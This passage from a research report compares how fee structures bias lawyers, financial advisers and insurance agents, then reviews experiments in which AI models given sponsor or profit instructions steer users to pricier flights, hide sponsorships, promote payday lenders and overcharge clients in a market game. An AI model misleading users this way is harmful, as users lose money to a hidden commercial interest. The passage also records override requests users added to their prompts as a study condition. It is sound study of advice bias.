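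Schwall's reported margin of error excludes a rise in guilty pleas as large as North Carolina's. But the court records didn't show whether a private lawyer was working for the state or for a paying client, so Schwall treated them all as if they had moved to flat fees. If only half of them had, the effect on that half's clients would be twice the measured effect, and the margin of error would include a rise of up to 5 points, so the two studies may not conflict.

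South Carolina also changed how it appointed lawyers. It had required lawyers to take cases, which it assigned at random. Under the new system, lawyers applied for contracts that they had to renew every year, and the state could drop those who did badly. Schwall points out that the need to renew gives lawyers a reason to work hard on their current cases even though the fee is fixed. The state may also have picked better lawyers.

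South Carolina lawyers probably also had more time to spare. Those who worked under both systems reported averaging 17 hours a case under hourly fees and 8.5 under flat fees, whereas the North Carolina cases took only 3.7 hours to begin with. It seems plausible that halving a 17-hour defense does less harm than trimming one that was already short, though neither study tested this.

Scotland's experience suggests that the terms of a flat fee can matter as much as the fact that it is flat. Scotland introduced fixed payments for its less serious criminal cases in 1999. Lawyers could collect the state's fee only if the client first pleaded not guilty, so they had a reason to advise against pleading guilty on the first day, but none to keep fighting much longer. Stephen, Fazio and Tata studied the effects of changes in publicly funded lawyers' contracts in *Incentives, criminal defence lawyers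 and plea bargaining*. According to Schwall's summary, they found that more cases got past the first stage and settled at the second.

### Hourly lawyers in federal court

Hourly fees should have the opposite effect and make cases longer. US federal courts assign poor defendants, largely at random, to either salaried public defenders or private lawyers paid by the hour. In *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, Iyengar (2007) studied about 45,000 cases from districts where the assignment appeared random. The hourly lawyers took about 20 days (roughly 10%) longer to finish a case, even when they negotiated a plea. Their clients were also nearly 1 percentage point less likely to plead guilty.

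This fits the incentive, especially as the courts then paid more for an hour in the courtroom than for an hour outside it. But in three districts where Iyengar could identify individual lawyers, the hourly lawyers had less experience, which may have made them slower, and had attended lower-ranked law schools. Those differences, together with caseload and the gap between the lawyers' pay and local market pay, accounted for the whole difference in plea rates.

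The extra time did not help the clients. Their expected sentences were nearly eight months longer, and they were more than 8 percentage points less likely to plead guilty to a lesser charge, which is often the best result a defendant can get. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, found that public defenders in San Francisco reduced the chance of prison by 22% compared with appointed private lawyers. Neither study isolates the effect of pay, but both suggest that a lawyer who keeps a case going isn't necessarily serving the client better.

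In many places, hourly fees work much like flat ones. *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* notes that appointed lawyers often face low caps on what they can earn from a case and reach them quickly. After that, they earn nothing for extra hours. North Carolina had no such cap, so it offers an unusually clear comparison between hourly and flat fees.

### What the lawyers told their clients

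Defendants in North Carolina more often pleaded guilty, and so stopped contesting the charge, when their lawyers were paid a flat fee. The defendants' own costs can't easily explain this. Those found guilty have to repay the cost of their lawyer. A long fight that failed increased that bill under hourly fees but not under flat fees, so flat fees gave defendants, if anything, slightly more reason to keep fighting.

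The lawyers' advice is the obvious possible explanation, but neither the court records nor the fee claims contain it. For example, a man accused of shoplifting might say that a friend saw him pay. An hourly lawyer might spend two hours finding the friend. A flat-fee lawyer might not look, and sincerely tell the man that his defense is weak. Another flat-fee lawyer might find the friend and think the defense is good, but recommend a guilty plea anyway to be done with the case. The records would show an early guilty plea in both flat-fee cases. Telling the man about the fee might help him question the second lawyer's recommendation, but it wouldn't make up for the first lawyer's failure to look for the friend.

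The rise in cases closed at the first meeting is consistent with poor preparation, since a lawyer can't investigate much in a day, but it is equally consistent with biased advice.

Lee attributes the worse results mainly to reduced effort, but the figures for women lawyers cast some doubt on this. Their reported hours and the time they took to close cases barely changed under the flat fee, while men's clearly fell. Incarceration still rose by 4.2 points among the women's clients, almost as much as the 4.8 points among the men's. The estimates of women's effort are imprecise and may have missed a real drop. If they are right, something other than effort must have changed, possibly the advice.

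Prosecutors' plea offers could also explain the change in outcomes. Schwall's model of plea bargaining assumes that the prosecutor knows how the defense lawyer is paid. The prosecutor has to offer a shorter sentence to the client of an hourly lawyer, because that lawyer would prepare harder for trial and would lose paid hours by settling. A flat-fee lawyer will accept a worse deal. Defendants could therefore receive longer sentences under flat fees even if their lawyers gave honest advice about every offer.

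The records also don't show who was guilty, so we can't conclude from them that any particular defendant should have held out. But convictions on the most serious original charge increased, which suggests that the additional guilty pleas were not especially good bargains.

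## Financial advice: commissions, and attempts to disclose or ban them

Court records don't contain what lawyers told their clients, but researchers can observe financial advice directly through what economists call audit studies. They train people to pose as clients, send them to working advisers and record what the advisers recommend.

A commission gives an adviser a reason not to recommend keeping an investment. Suppose a client has $50,000 in an index fund, a low-fee fund that holds a whole market instead of employing a manager to pick shares. Her adviser earns nothing if he tells her to keep it, but if he moves the money into a managed fund that charges 2.4% a year, she pays $1,200 a year and the fund company passes some of it to him.

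### What advisers told visitors

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, had visitors show different portfolios to US advisers. Some portfolios reflected return chasing, the mistake of buying whatever has recently done well, which is profitable for advisers. Others earned advisers little, such as those holding shares in the visitor's own employer or index funds with very low fees.

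An adviser paid by commission has a reason to recommend that a client sell her investments, whether they are her employer's shares or index funds. Selling is clearly good advice if she has a lot of money in her employer's shares, because she could lose her job and her savings together. Low-cost, well-diversified index funds don't carry that risk, so an honest adviser would usually tell her to keep them.

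The advisers encouraged visitors to chase returns and pushed managed funds with higher fees, even when the visitor already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. That case directly tested whether advisers would tell a client to keep a good portfolio, and they did badly. But the study varied the portfolios and not the advisers' pay, so it can't show whether pay caused the advice. An adviser who sincerely believed that good managers beat the market would have given the same advice for a flat fee.

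It is also hard to say how bad the advice was, because economists and regulators disagree about which investments suit whom. A European Commission study sent mystery shoppers on 1,200 visits in 27 countries and rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. But the study counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky, which most economists would dispute.

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) avoided most of this difficulty by studying life insurance in India. Term insurance pays out only if the client dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with savings, so they also pay out if the client survives. In one example, a 35-year-old man pays the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation about 25,000 rupees (roughly $500) a year for 16 years for an endowment policy. He could instead buy term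 insurance with the same basic cover for about 2,800 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates. His family would then receive more money whenever he died, and if he was still alive after 25 years he would have 50% more.

The agent earns more from the opposite choice. One Indian bank that sold insurance allowed first-year commissions of up to 35% of the premium on savings policies and 25% on term policies. At those rates, the endowment policy in the example would earn an agent about 8,800 rupees in the first year, and the term policy about 700.

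Researchers sent visitors to life insurance agents 229 times in Ahmedabad and 594 times in Chennai, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organization. In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent recommended a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then told visitors to say that they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Agents still recommended term insurance in only 9% of the pilot visits that followed.

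In the main experiment on the quality of advice, Anagol and colleagues randomly varied what visitors said they needed. Half asked for affordable protection for their families, which term insurance provides. The others said they lacked the discipline to save, which might justify a savings policy such as whole life, since stopping the payments is so costly. Agents recommended buying only term insurance to 5% of the visitors who needed it, and only whole life to 74%.

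Some agents backed this up with absurd or false claims. One said that term insurance was "not for women", and another asked a visitor who wanted it whether he was planning to kill himself. A third offered a whole life policy and called it term insurance. More commonly, agents argued that the client would probably live another twenty years, so the premiums on a term policy would be wasted.

A client who stops paying into a savings policy within three years may get nothing back, and one who cashes in early may lose more than 70% of the accumulated value. Even an honest adviser might therefore tell a client who already has such a policy to keep paying. The researchers scored agents on which policy they recommended, so the results don't show how often agents warned visitors about these losses. They also didn't test advice to keep an existing policy, because all the visitors came as buyers.

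### Agreeing with the client

The Indian agents' recommendations depended on visitors' stated beliefs and needs as well as on commissions. The researchers also varied whether visitors said they had heard that term insurance, or whole life, might be good for them. Hearing that a visitor had a good opinion of term insurance made agents 10 percentage points more likely to include it in their recommendation, and hearing that the visitor needed it made them 12 points more likely to do so.

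Agents went along with a visitor's mistaken belief even when correcting it would have led to a policy with a higher commission. Anagol and colleagues attribute this to the risk that contradicting a client would lose the sale, since an agent earns nothing unless the client buys. In an AI system, the same behavior would be called sycophancy. Agents gave a visitor's belief no less weight when it contradicted what he said he needed, which suggests they weren't using it as a clue to his needs.

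Agents who gave in to the client usually gave up little commission. Most of them added a term policy to a whole life policy instead of replacing it. The few who recommended term insurance to visitors who both needed and favored it suggested about 2.3 million rupees of cover for 31,000 rupees a year. Agents who recommended whole life to similar visitors suggested 522,000 rupees of cover for nearly the same premium, 28,000 rupees a year. At the commission rates above, an agent would earn about 7,750 rupees in the first year from the term policy and 9,800 from the whole life policy, a much smaller gap than the one between 700 and 8,800.

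This fits the visitors' reports that agents typically began by working out how much the client could afford to pay each month, not how much cover the family needed. A client who asks for cheap protection can therefore get the right kind of policy and still put far more money into it than she intended. A test that checks only which product an adviser recommends would not detect this overspending.

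Agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention term insurance in their recommendation when visitors showed some knowledge of insurance. They also gave slightly better advice to visitors who needed term insurance but believed in whole life if those visitors said the suggestion had come from another agent rather than a friend. In both cases, though, agents mostly added term insurance to the expensive policy instead of replacing it.

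### Advisers who make the same mistakes with their own money

The usual explanation for this is that advisers know their recommendations are poor but make them because they earn more that way. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) tested this explanation by looking at what advisers bought for themselves. It used records from two large Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013, covering almost 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. The advisers earned commissions on the mutual funds they sold and were free to recommend funds from any company.

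| Measure | Clients | Advisers' own money |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fee of the funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in index and similar funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Past-year performance of funds they bought (100 = best) | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return compared with a market benchmark, after all fees and rebates | about −3.2% | about −3.0% |

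The advisers invested their own money in most of the ways that critics fault them for investing clients' money. They traded more than their clients, chased returns slightly more and held slightly more expensive funds. Clients also picked up habits from their advisers. When an adviser died, retired or left the industry, most of the clients moved together to a new adviser at the same firm. By following these clients, the researchers separated the clients' habits from the advisers' and found that advisers strongly affected the fees clients paid.

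Advisers kept buying expensive funds for themselves after they had left the industry and had no clients to persuade. This is evidence against the objection that they might buy such funds as a sales technique, so that they can tell clients they own the same ones. Advisers with large personal portfolios, who would lose the most money by pretending, also invested more like their clients than other advisers did.

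Advisers trailed the benchmark by about 3% a year even after counting the commissions they collected on their own purchases, as the last row of the table shows. Those commissions made expensive funds cheaper for advisers than for clients, but advisers would still have done better with index funds. More than half of the largest Canadian fund companies offered a passive option.

American real estate agents also give advice they don't follow. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research by Levitt and Syverson, which found that agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices. This is similar to the lawsuit in the first section. An agent on a 3% commission gains only $300 if the client waits for an extra $10,000, but does much of the extra work. An agent selling their own house keeps the whole $10,000, so they have more reason to wait.

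Sincere mistakes explain only part of the bad advice. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the Canadian research, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, though it traced most of the differences in advisers' earnings to differences in their beliefs. The published version of the Indian insurance study (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) added a survey of agents, which suggested that the poor advice reflected both commissions and limited knowledge of the products. The official study guide for Indian agents even stated that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance.

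If an adviser sincerely believes in an expensive fund, changing how he is paid will not change his advice, at least not soon. By this report's definition, he has no fee bias. His clients lose just as much, however, and will have more trouble protecting themselves, because he shows no signs of dishonesty and is very persuasive when he truthfully says that he owns the fund himself.

Commissions may still have influenced who gives the advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm could respond to commissions by hiring people who sincerely recommend expensive products. They doubt that this happened at the two firms they studied, where advisers faced little screening and survived if they attracted enough clients. But the market can also select for such advisers, since one who recommended only index funds would presumably earn little commission and might have to find other work. A provider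 choosing among versions of an AI model could select for profitable advice in the same way.

If selection matters, removing commissions would have a delayed effect. A study that followed the same advisers for a year after the change might find no difference, while one that compared the profession at two points ten years apart might find a large one.

### Telling clients about the commission

The most common remedy is to keep the commission but require the adviser to disclose it to the client. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call disclosure the one constant among very different policies on conflicts of interest. Disclosure is inexpensive to implement and leaves the choice to the client. It works if the client discounts the advice by the right amount and the adviser doesn't change the advice in response.

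Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions with jars of coins. They had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University play either advisers or guessers. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers saw the suggestion but could view the jar for only about ten seconds from a few feet away. They earned more for accurate guesses.

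Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. In half of the conditions with this conflict, the guesser saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Compared with the advice from advisers who had no conflict, disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68. Guessers therefore had to discount the advice by another $4 to do as well as they would have without disclosure. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict.

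They offer two reasons why advisers exaggerate more. The strategic reason is that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice exaggerates to compensate. The moral reason is that an adviser who has given fair warning may feel less guilty about misleading people, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

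The experimental evidence that disclosure can make advice worse is stronger than the evidence that it leaves clients worse off. FORRT's public record of replications lists Sunita Sah's 2019 direct replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* as successful. Advisers, this time advising on house prices, again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. But Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made the recipients' estimates higher or less accurate.

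Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce advisers' bias as well as increase it. Disclosure reminds advisers of whatever norm they think applies, so it reduces bias where the norm is to put clients first and increases it where everyone expects people to look after themselves. The students with the coin jars had no profession and no continuing clients, so they were probably closer to the second situation than a conscientious financial planner would be.

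Real advisers also have reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a coin-jar market and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse. They also suggest that requiring disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That seems optimistic for life insurance. Advisers can earn a reputation for honesty only if clients eventually learn who was honest, and someone who buys the wrong policy may not find out for 25 years. The Indian agents who thought they had a rival improved their advice only a little.

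In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are skeptical of the more encouraging experiments for a different reason. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. The Canadian advisers were mostly not lying. A client who learned about the commission would know that her adviser had a reason to mislead her, but would also see that he believed what he was saying. It isn't clear how much she should discount his advice, or whether she would manage to discount it at all.

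Even a suspicious client may find it awkward to reject her adviser's recommendation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments, one with real money at stake for both parties, in which disclosure lowered trust in the advice but could also create pressure to follow it. People worried that refusing would look like an accusation. This might matter especially for a client who wants to do nothing. If she keeps her old fund just after her adviser has mentioned the commission on a new one, she may feel that she is accusing him of dishonesty.

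### When Indian agents had to disclose

From July 1, 2010, Indian agents had to tell clients what commission they would earn on unit-linked policies, a type of savings policy that invests in shares. They already had to disclose the total charges, so the only new information was how much of those charges went to the agent. Anagol and colleagues sent visitors to ask agents about these policies shortly before and after the change.

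Before the disclosure rule, agents recommended a unit-linked policy in 80% to 90% of visits. The weekly figure fell immediately afterward to between 40% and 65%. Adjusted for insurer type, meeting place and individual visitor, the estimated drop was 19 percentage points. Agents shifted to recommending whole life policies, which also paid high commissions but had no disclosure requirement. They did not recommend term insurance any more often.

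The comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized parts of the study. After the change, visitors met more agents from the state insurer, and the meetings took place in different locations. The drop among private insurers' agents alone was not statistically significant. Still, a gradual market trend would not easily explain a sudden fall in the week of the new rule.

The students in the laboratory, who couldn't steer anyone to a different jar, responded to disclosure by exaggerating more. The Indian agents could avoid disclosure altogether by selling another product. Their response to the rule suggests that they thought clients would care about the commission. A rule that covered every policy would have left them no way to avoid disclosure, but it might have led them to exaggerate as the students did.

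It didn't help to ask, either. The researchers had some visitors say that they wanted to know more about the commission, and agents were no less likely to recommend unit-linked policies to them. (Experiments on AI advisers, which the next section describes, include a version of this remedy in which users learn what objective the system has.)

### Banning commissions

Several governments have gone further. In August 2009, India's mutual fund regulator stopped funds from charging the entry fees that paid brokers. Australia banned commissions and similar payments in 2012, and the UK banned commissions in 2013. In the United States, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise the returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. On $100,000 that would otherwise grow at 5% a year, the extra point would add about $55,000 over 20 years.

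Linnainmaa and colleagues expect commission bans to save clients less than policymakers hope. Before fees, the Canadian clients' investments performed about as well as the market, so nearly all of their 3% shortfall came from costs. A ban would take the commission out of the fund's fee, but clients would then have to pay their advisers some other way, so they would gain only if their total costs fell. Advisers who still believe in managed funds would keep recommending them, and their clients would keep paying the fund managers.

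None of the studies above followed advisers through a ban, so this prediction is based on how they behaved while commissions were legal. It is most convincing for the first few years after a ban. Over a longer period, a ban could change who becomes an adviser, and would remove fund companies' main way of rewarding advisers who favor their products.

The main argument against banning commissions is that people with little money would stop getting advice. The median client in the Canadian data had about 23,500 Canadian dollars invested. At the average fee, she paid about 555 dollars a year, part of which went to her adviser, and she may never have noticed the charge. Many people in her position would probably refuse to pay a bill for several hundred dollars. Anagol and colleagues cite Indian press coverage from early 2011 of mutual funds struggling to attract small investors. That would be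 consistent with small investors losing access to advice, but press coverage can't show that the ban on entry fees was the cause.

How much a client loses by going without advice depends on what she does instead. If she buys an index fund, she is probably better off than the average Canadian client with an adviser. If she leaves her savings in cash, or never insures her life, expensive advice might have been better than none. About 90% of Indians who buy life insurance do so through an agent, and some might never have bought any without an agent's sales pitch. The audit visits couldn't measure this benefit because every visitor had already decided to buy.

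Economic theory also offers a defense of commissions. Inderst and Ottaviani have argued that product companies may pay commissions to give advisers a reason to find out what suits each client. Commissions don't appear to have had that effect on the agents in India, since most of them recommended the same kind of policy whatever the visitor needed.

The Indian disclosure rule suggests that a narrow ban on commissions might leave clients with worse products than before. If a government bans commissions on funds but not on insurance that includes savings, advisers can move their clients from funds to that insurance.

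### A duty to put the client first

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the client's interests ahead of one's own. Unlike a ban on commissions, it allows the adviser to accept one as long as the recommendation would be right without it. The US Department of Labor issued a rule in 2016 that would have imposed this duty on people who advise on retirement accounts, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018.

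The Canadian advisers had no fiduciary duty. The law required them only to deal fairly, honestly and in good faith, and to recommend investments that suited the client's goals and risk tolerance. A stronger duty would give clients a remedy against trades that served only the adviser, but it would probably do less about the more common problem of advisers recommending poor investments that they also buy themselves. An adviser accused of putting his own interests first could truthfully tell a court that he had bought the same fund with his retirement savings.

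A duty of loyalty therefore does not address sincere mistakes unless the law also requires competence. For example, a rule might require advisers to compare each recommendation with a cheap alternative and record why the extra cost was worthwhile. For advice on whether to switch funds, the alternative would be the fund the client already owns. An adviser who believes in managed funds would at least have to consider the cost of switching, though he might well convince himself that it was worth paying.

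Enforcement is difficult because clients who can't tell that their advice was bad rarely complain. Regulators could send their own trained visitors, as the researchers did, and check whether advisers ever tell somebody with a good portfolio to leave it alone. Proposals to place fiduciary duties on providers of AI assistants (covered in a later section) would also need a way to detect bad advice that users can't recognize.

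## Experiments that give AI advisers a conflict of interest

Advertising is the nearest thing most AI assistants have to a commission, and it grew quickly in 2026. ChatGPT began carrying ads early in the year. By the end of August it had more than a billion weekly users and tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026) reports that ads were on sale in 63 countries by September 24, up from only the United States in April. Annualized ad revenue was $1 billion in August. OpenAI's finance chief put it at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The latest rate may not last, since it followed holiday sales.

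Google sells ads alongside its AI search answers, Microsoft sells them in Copilot, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see in its apps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* that Anthropic carries no ads. In their theoretical model, heavy advertising earns more at first but drives away users who might later have subscribed, so a company with strong rivals has some reason to limit its ads.

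OpenAI's announcement mentions people who use ChatGPT to choose business software or plan a renovation. The best advice for them may be to buy nothing, but no advertiser pays for that advice. Ads could also make advice worse indirectly, by discouraging users from sharing information. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. A restaurant owner who asks whether to close might not mention her debts for fear of seeing ads for loans, and the assistant would then advise her without knowing the most important fact.

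### A sponsored flight at twice the price

A business can influence its assistant's advice more directly by telling it to favor sponsors. Wu and colleagues, whose flight-booking experiment came up in the first section, sorted the resulting conflicts into seven kinds. The assistant can recommend a sponsored product over a less expensive one, interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored product, or describe one in flattering terms. It can hide the sponsorship, or a drawback such as the price. It can also send users to a service they don't need, or to one likely to harm them.

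In the main test, a user wanted to fly to Mumbai that day. The model saw two similar flights, an unsponsored one at $500 to $699 and a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results. Rewording the instruction to favor the sponsors made no significant difference. The researchers ran 100 trials per model for each combination of reasoning setting and the user's apparent wealth.

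In a second test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight. The researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it mentioned the sponsorship. The table shows results for four leading models from 2025, averaged over the different settings. Its last two columns come from separate tests of a general assistant.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Hid the sponsorship of a flight it brought up | Suggested an unneeded study service | Suggested a harmful lender |
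|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | 47% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% | 39% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 25% | 0–1% |

A model that did well on one test often did badly on another. GPT-5.1 never suggested the study service but usually suggested the lender. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four models to recommend the more expensive flight or the lender, but it almost never mentioned the sponsorship. It always gave the price, and it hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user had chosen, whereas Grok did so about 95% of the time.

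Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in the second test. But on average, the models hid the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight, and hid the price in 21%. The models therefore differed from the Indian agents who lied about insurance, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

A follow-up examined whether the money itself mattered. The instructions now stated that the company would earn 1%, 10% or 20% of the price of a sponsored ticket, and they also stated how much money the user had. The researchers then estimated how each model weighed the two, using this formula:

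chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and σ converts the total into a probability. The number *α* reflects the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. The model gives more weight to the extra cost to the user when *β* is high, and to the company's commission when *γ* is high. The researchers rescaled *β* and *γ* to make them comparable.

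Most models responded to the cost to the user, but they responded less strongly and less consistently to the commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, *β* was 2.57 and *γ* was 0.01. Some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

That doesn't explain what Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found when they repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. When the user had $5,000, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 71% of trials at a 1% commission ($13.50 on a $1,350 ticket), 70% at 10% ($135) and 71% at 20% ($270). The model seems to have responded to the request to favor sponsors but not to the size of the commission. A human adviser's temptation normally grows with the commission. If other models behave like this one, capping commissions would improve their advice only by leading businesses to change the instructions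 they give the models.

On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed rich and 49% of those who seemed poor. The researchers signaled wealth mainly through occupation, such as neurosurgeon or warehouse worker. However, the rich users were traveling for reasons such as a concert or a vacation, while most of the poor users had an emergency at home or at work, so part of the gap could reflect the reason for the trip.

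Stating the user's wealth directly avoids that problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500 and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Most of that rise came between $500 and $5,000, the range in which the user can first afford the more expensive sponsored ticket. So the model may have been avoiding recommendations that users couldn't follow more than protecting poor users. By contrast, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched on recommended the more expensive flight in 93% of trials with users who couldn't afford either ticket.

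Neither longer reasoning nor better instructions reliably solved the problem. Reasoning made models about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the more expensive flight to rich users, and its effect for poor users was within the margin of error. Most models became more helpful to users when told to act only in the customer's best interests. But for unclear reasons, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time after the same instruction.

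### When the user needs nothing more

The test of unneeded services comes closest to advice on whether to continue or stop, because neither flight test raised the question of whether to travel at all. A student asked for help with a math problem that the model could solve by itself. The model had instructions to promote three study services (Chegg, Brainly and Photomath) when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Once the model had solved the problem, the student needed nothing more, so the honest course was not to promote any of them.

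All ten models in this test tried to solve every problem, so none withheld an answer to send the student to a sponsor. But seven sometimes went on to recommend a study service. (Wu and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's recommendation rate as 39% in their results and 31% in their introduction.) Asking a model to reason first usually made these recommendations more common. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 13% to 74%.

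The instruction allowed promotion only when the user needed it, so a model could obey it by not mentioning the sponsors, as GPT-5.1 did. The other models either misjudged the student's needs or disregarded the condition. A human adviser who wanted the commission might make the same convenient misjudgment.

Still, mentioning a study service after a complete answer is only mildly bad advice. The student hadn't asked whether to pay for help, and the test didn't record whether the model claimed she needed it. A more direct test would have her ask whether to hire a tutor or carry on alone, and compare the model's answers with and without a sponsor.

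In the test of harmful services, users described a financial problem and asked what to do. One user, for example, was a few hundred dollars short on rent, and another had just gambled away their life savings. The sponsors were two payday lenders, companies that offer small, expensive loans to people who often struggle to repay them. Borrowing from one would add to the gambler's losses. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials, and two models suggested them every time when they answered with little or no reasoning.

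Claude received the same instructions and almost never suggested the lenders, so the instructions didn't make the bad advice inevitable. The advice depended partly on how each company had trained its model. But Claude's restraint was specific to serious harm, as the same model still recommended a study service in a quarter of the math trials.

### What happened when users asked for a comparison

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download, including two that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, and on two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. They recommended an unneeded study service in 68% of trials, with rates ranging from 1% for a small IBM model to 100% for two Google models.

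All twelve models did badly on the loan test. The ten downloadable models promoted payday lenders in 96% of trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if it warned the user against payday loans. They checked 30 replies and put such errors below 2%, but the sample is too small to establish that. Even if all 30 were counted correctly, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. At that rate, the models would still have promoted the lenders in most trials.

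The researchers then added a short request to the user's message in the flight test, leaving the company's instructions unchanged.

| What the user added | Dearer flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Dearer flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Stop acting for the booking site and be my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
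| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Neither study reports a run of the flight test without sponsors, so readers can't directly subtract the models' ordinary behavior from the results. But the rate fell from 46.9% to 3.7% when users told the models to ignore the sponsorship, which suggests that the company's instruction caused nearly all of the effect.

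The request for a table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the downloadable models that instruction worked almost as well without a table. Users may therefore have escaped the bias mainly by saying exactly how to choose, although the study's title attributes the effect to the table. Someone deciding whether to continue a lawsuit or a failing project usually can't say exactly how to choose, because she wants advice on how to weigh the options. She could still ask for a table that includes stopping as an option, but the experiment doesn't show whether this would help.

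Maier and colleagues treat harmful loans as an exception that comparison can't fix, arguing that people in financial distress are in no position to shop around. But they didn't try the request for a table in the loan test. It might work there too, since a table showing the cost of each way to raise $300 would make a payday loan look bad. The harder problem is that few desperate people would think to ask for one.

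The replication also showed that such measurements can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. Another AI model read each reply and classified which flight it recommended. Three different judge models, given the same 1,000 replies, produced rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the more expensive flight. An early version of the experiment found that models hid the sponsorship in only 3% of cases, but the judge had also been shown the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and wrongly counted this as telling the user. Small differences between models in these studies therefore mean little. The drop after the request for a table is more reliable, because the resulting rate was below 2% with all three judges.

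### AI experts in an artificial market

Erlei gave the models earnings of their own, which the sponsorship experiments had not done. The game closely follows the theory of the dishonest mechanic. Four experts compete for four clients, and each client is equally likely to have a large or a small problem. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. A minor treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. The client gains 10 if the expert solves the problem and nothing otherwise, and pays the expert's price in either case. A client who stays away from the experts gets 1.6.

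The experts post a price for each treatment before the clients choose an expert. Only the expert learns how large the client's problem is. Erlei compared a market with no rules to one with verifiability and one with liability. Under verifiability, the client can see which treatment she received, so the expert can't charge for the other one. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can still overcharge.

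In one set of games, real people were the clients and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, played the experts. It was instructed to care only about the expert's earnings and was also told that real people would win or lose money. The table shows its prices, what it did, and what clients could expect to gain on average. The last column shows the gain economic theory predicts if selfish experts compete fully on price.

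| Rule | Price of minor / major treatment | What Claude did | Client's average gain | Gain predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 5 | Always gave the minor treatment and charged for the major one | 0 | 2 |
| Verifiability | 4 / 7 | Always gave the minor treatment | 1 | 5 |
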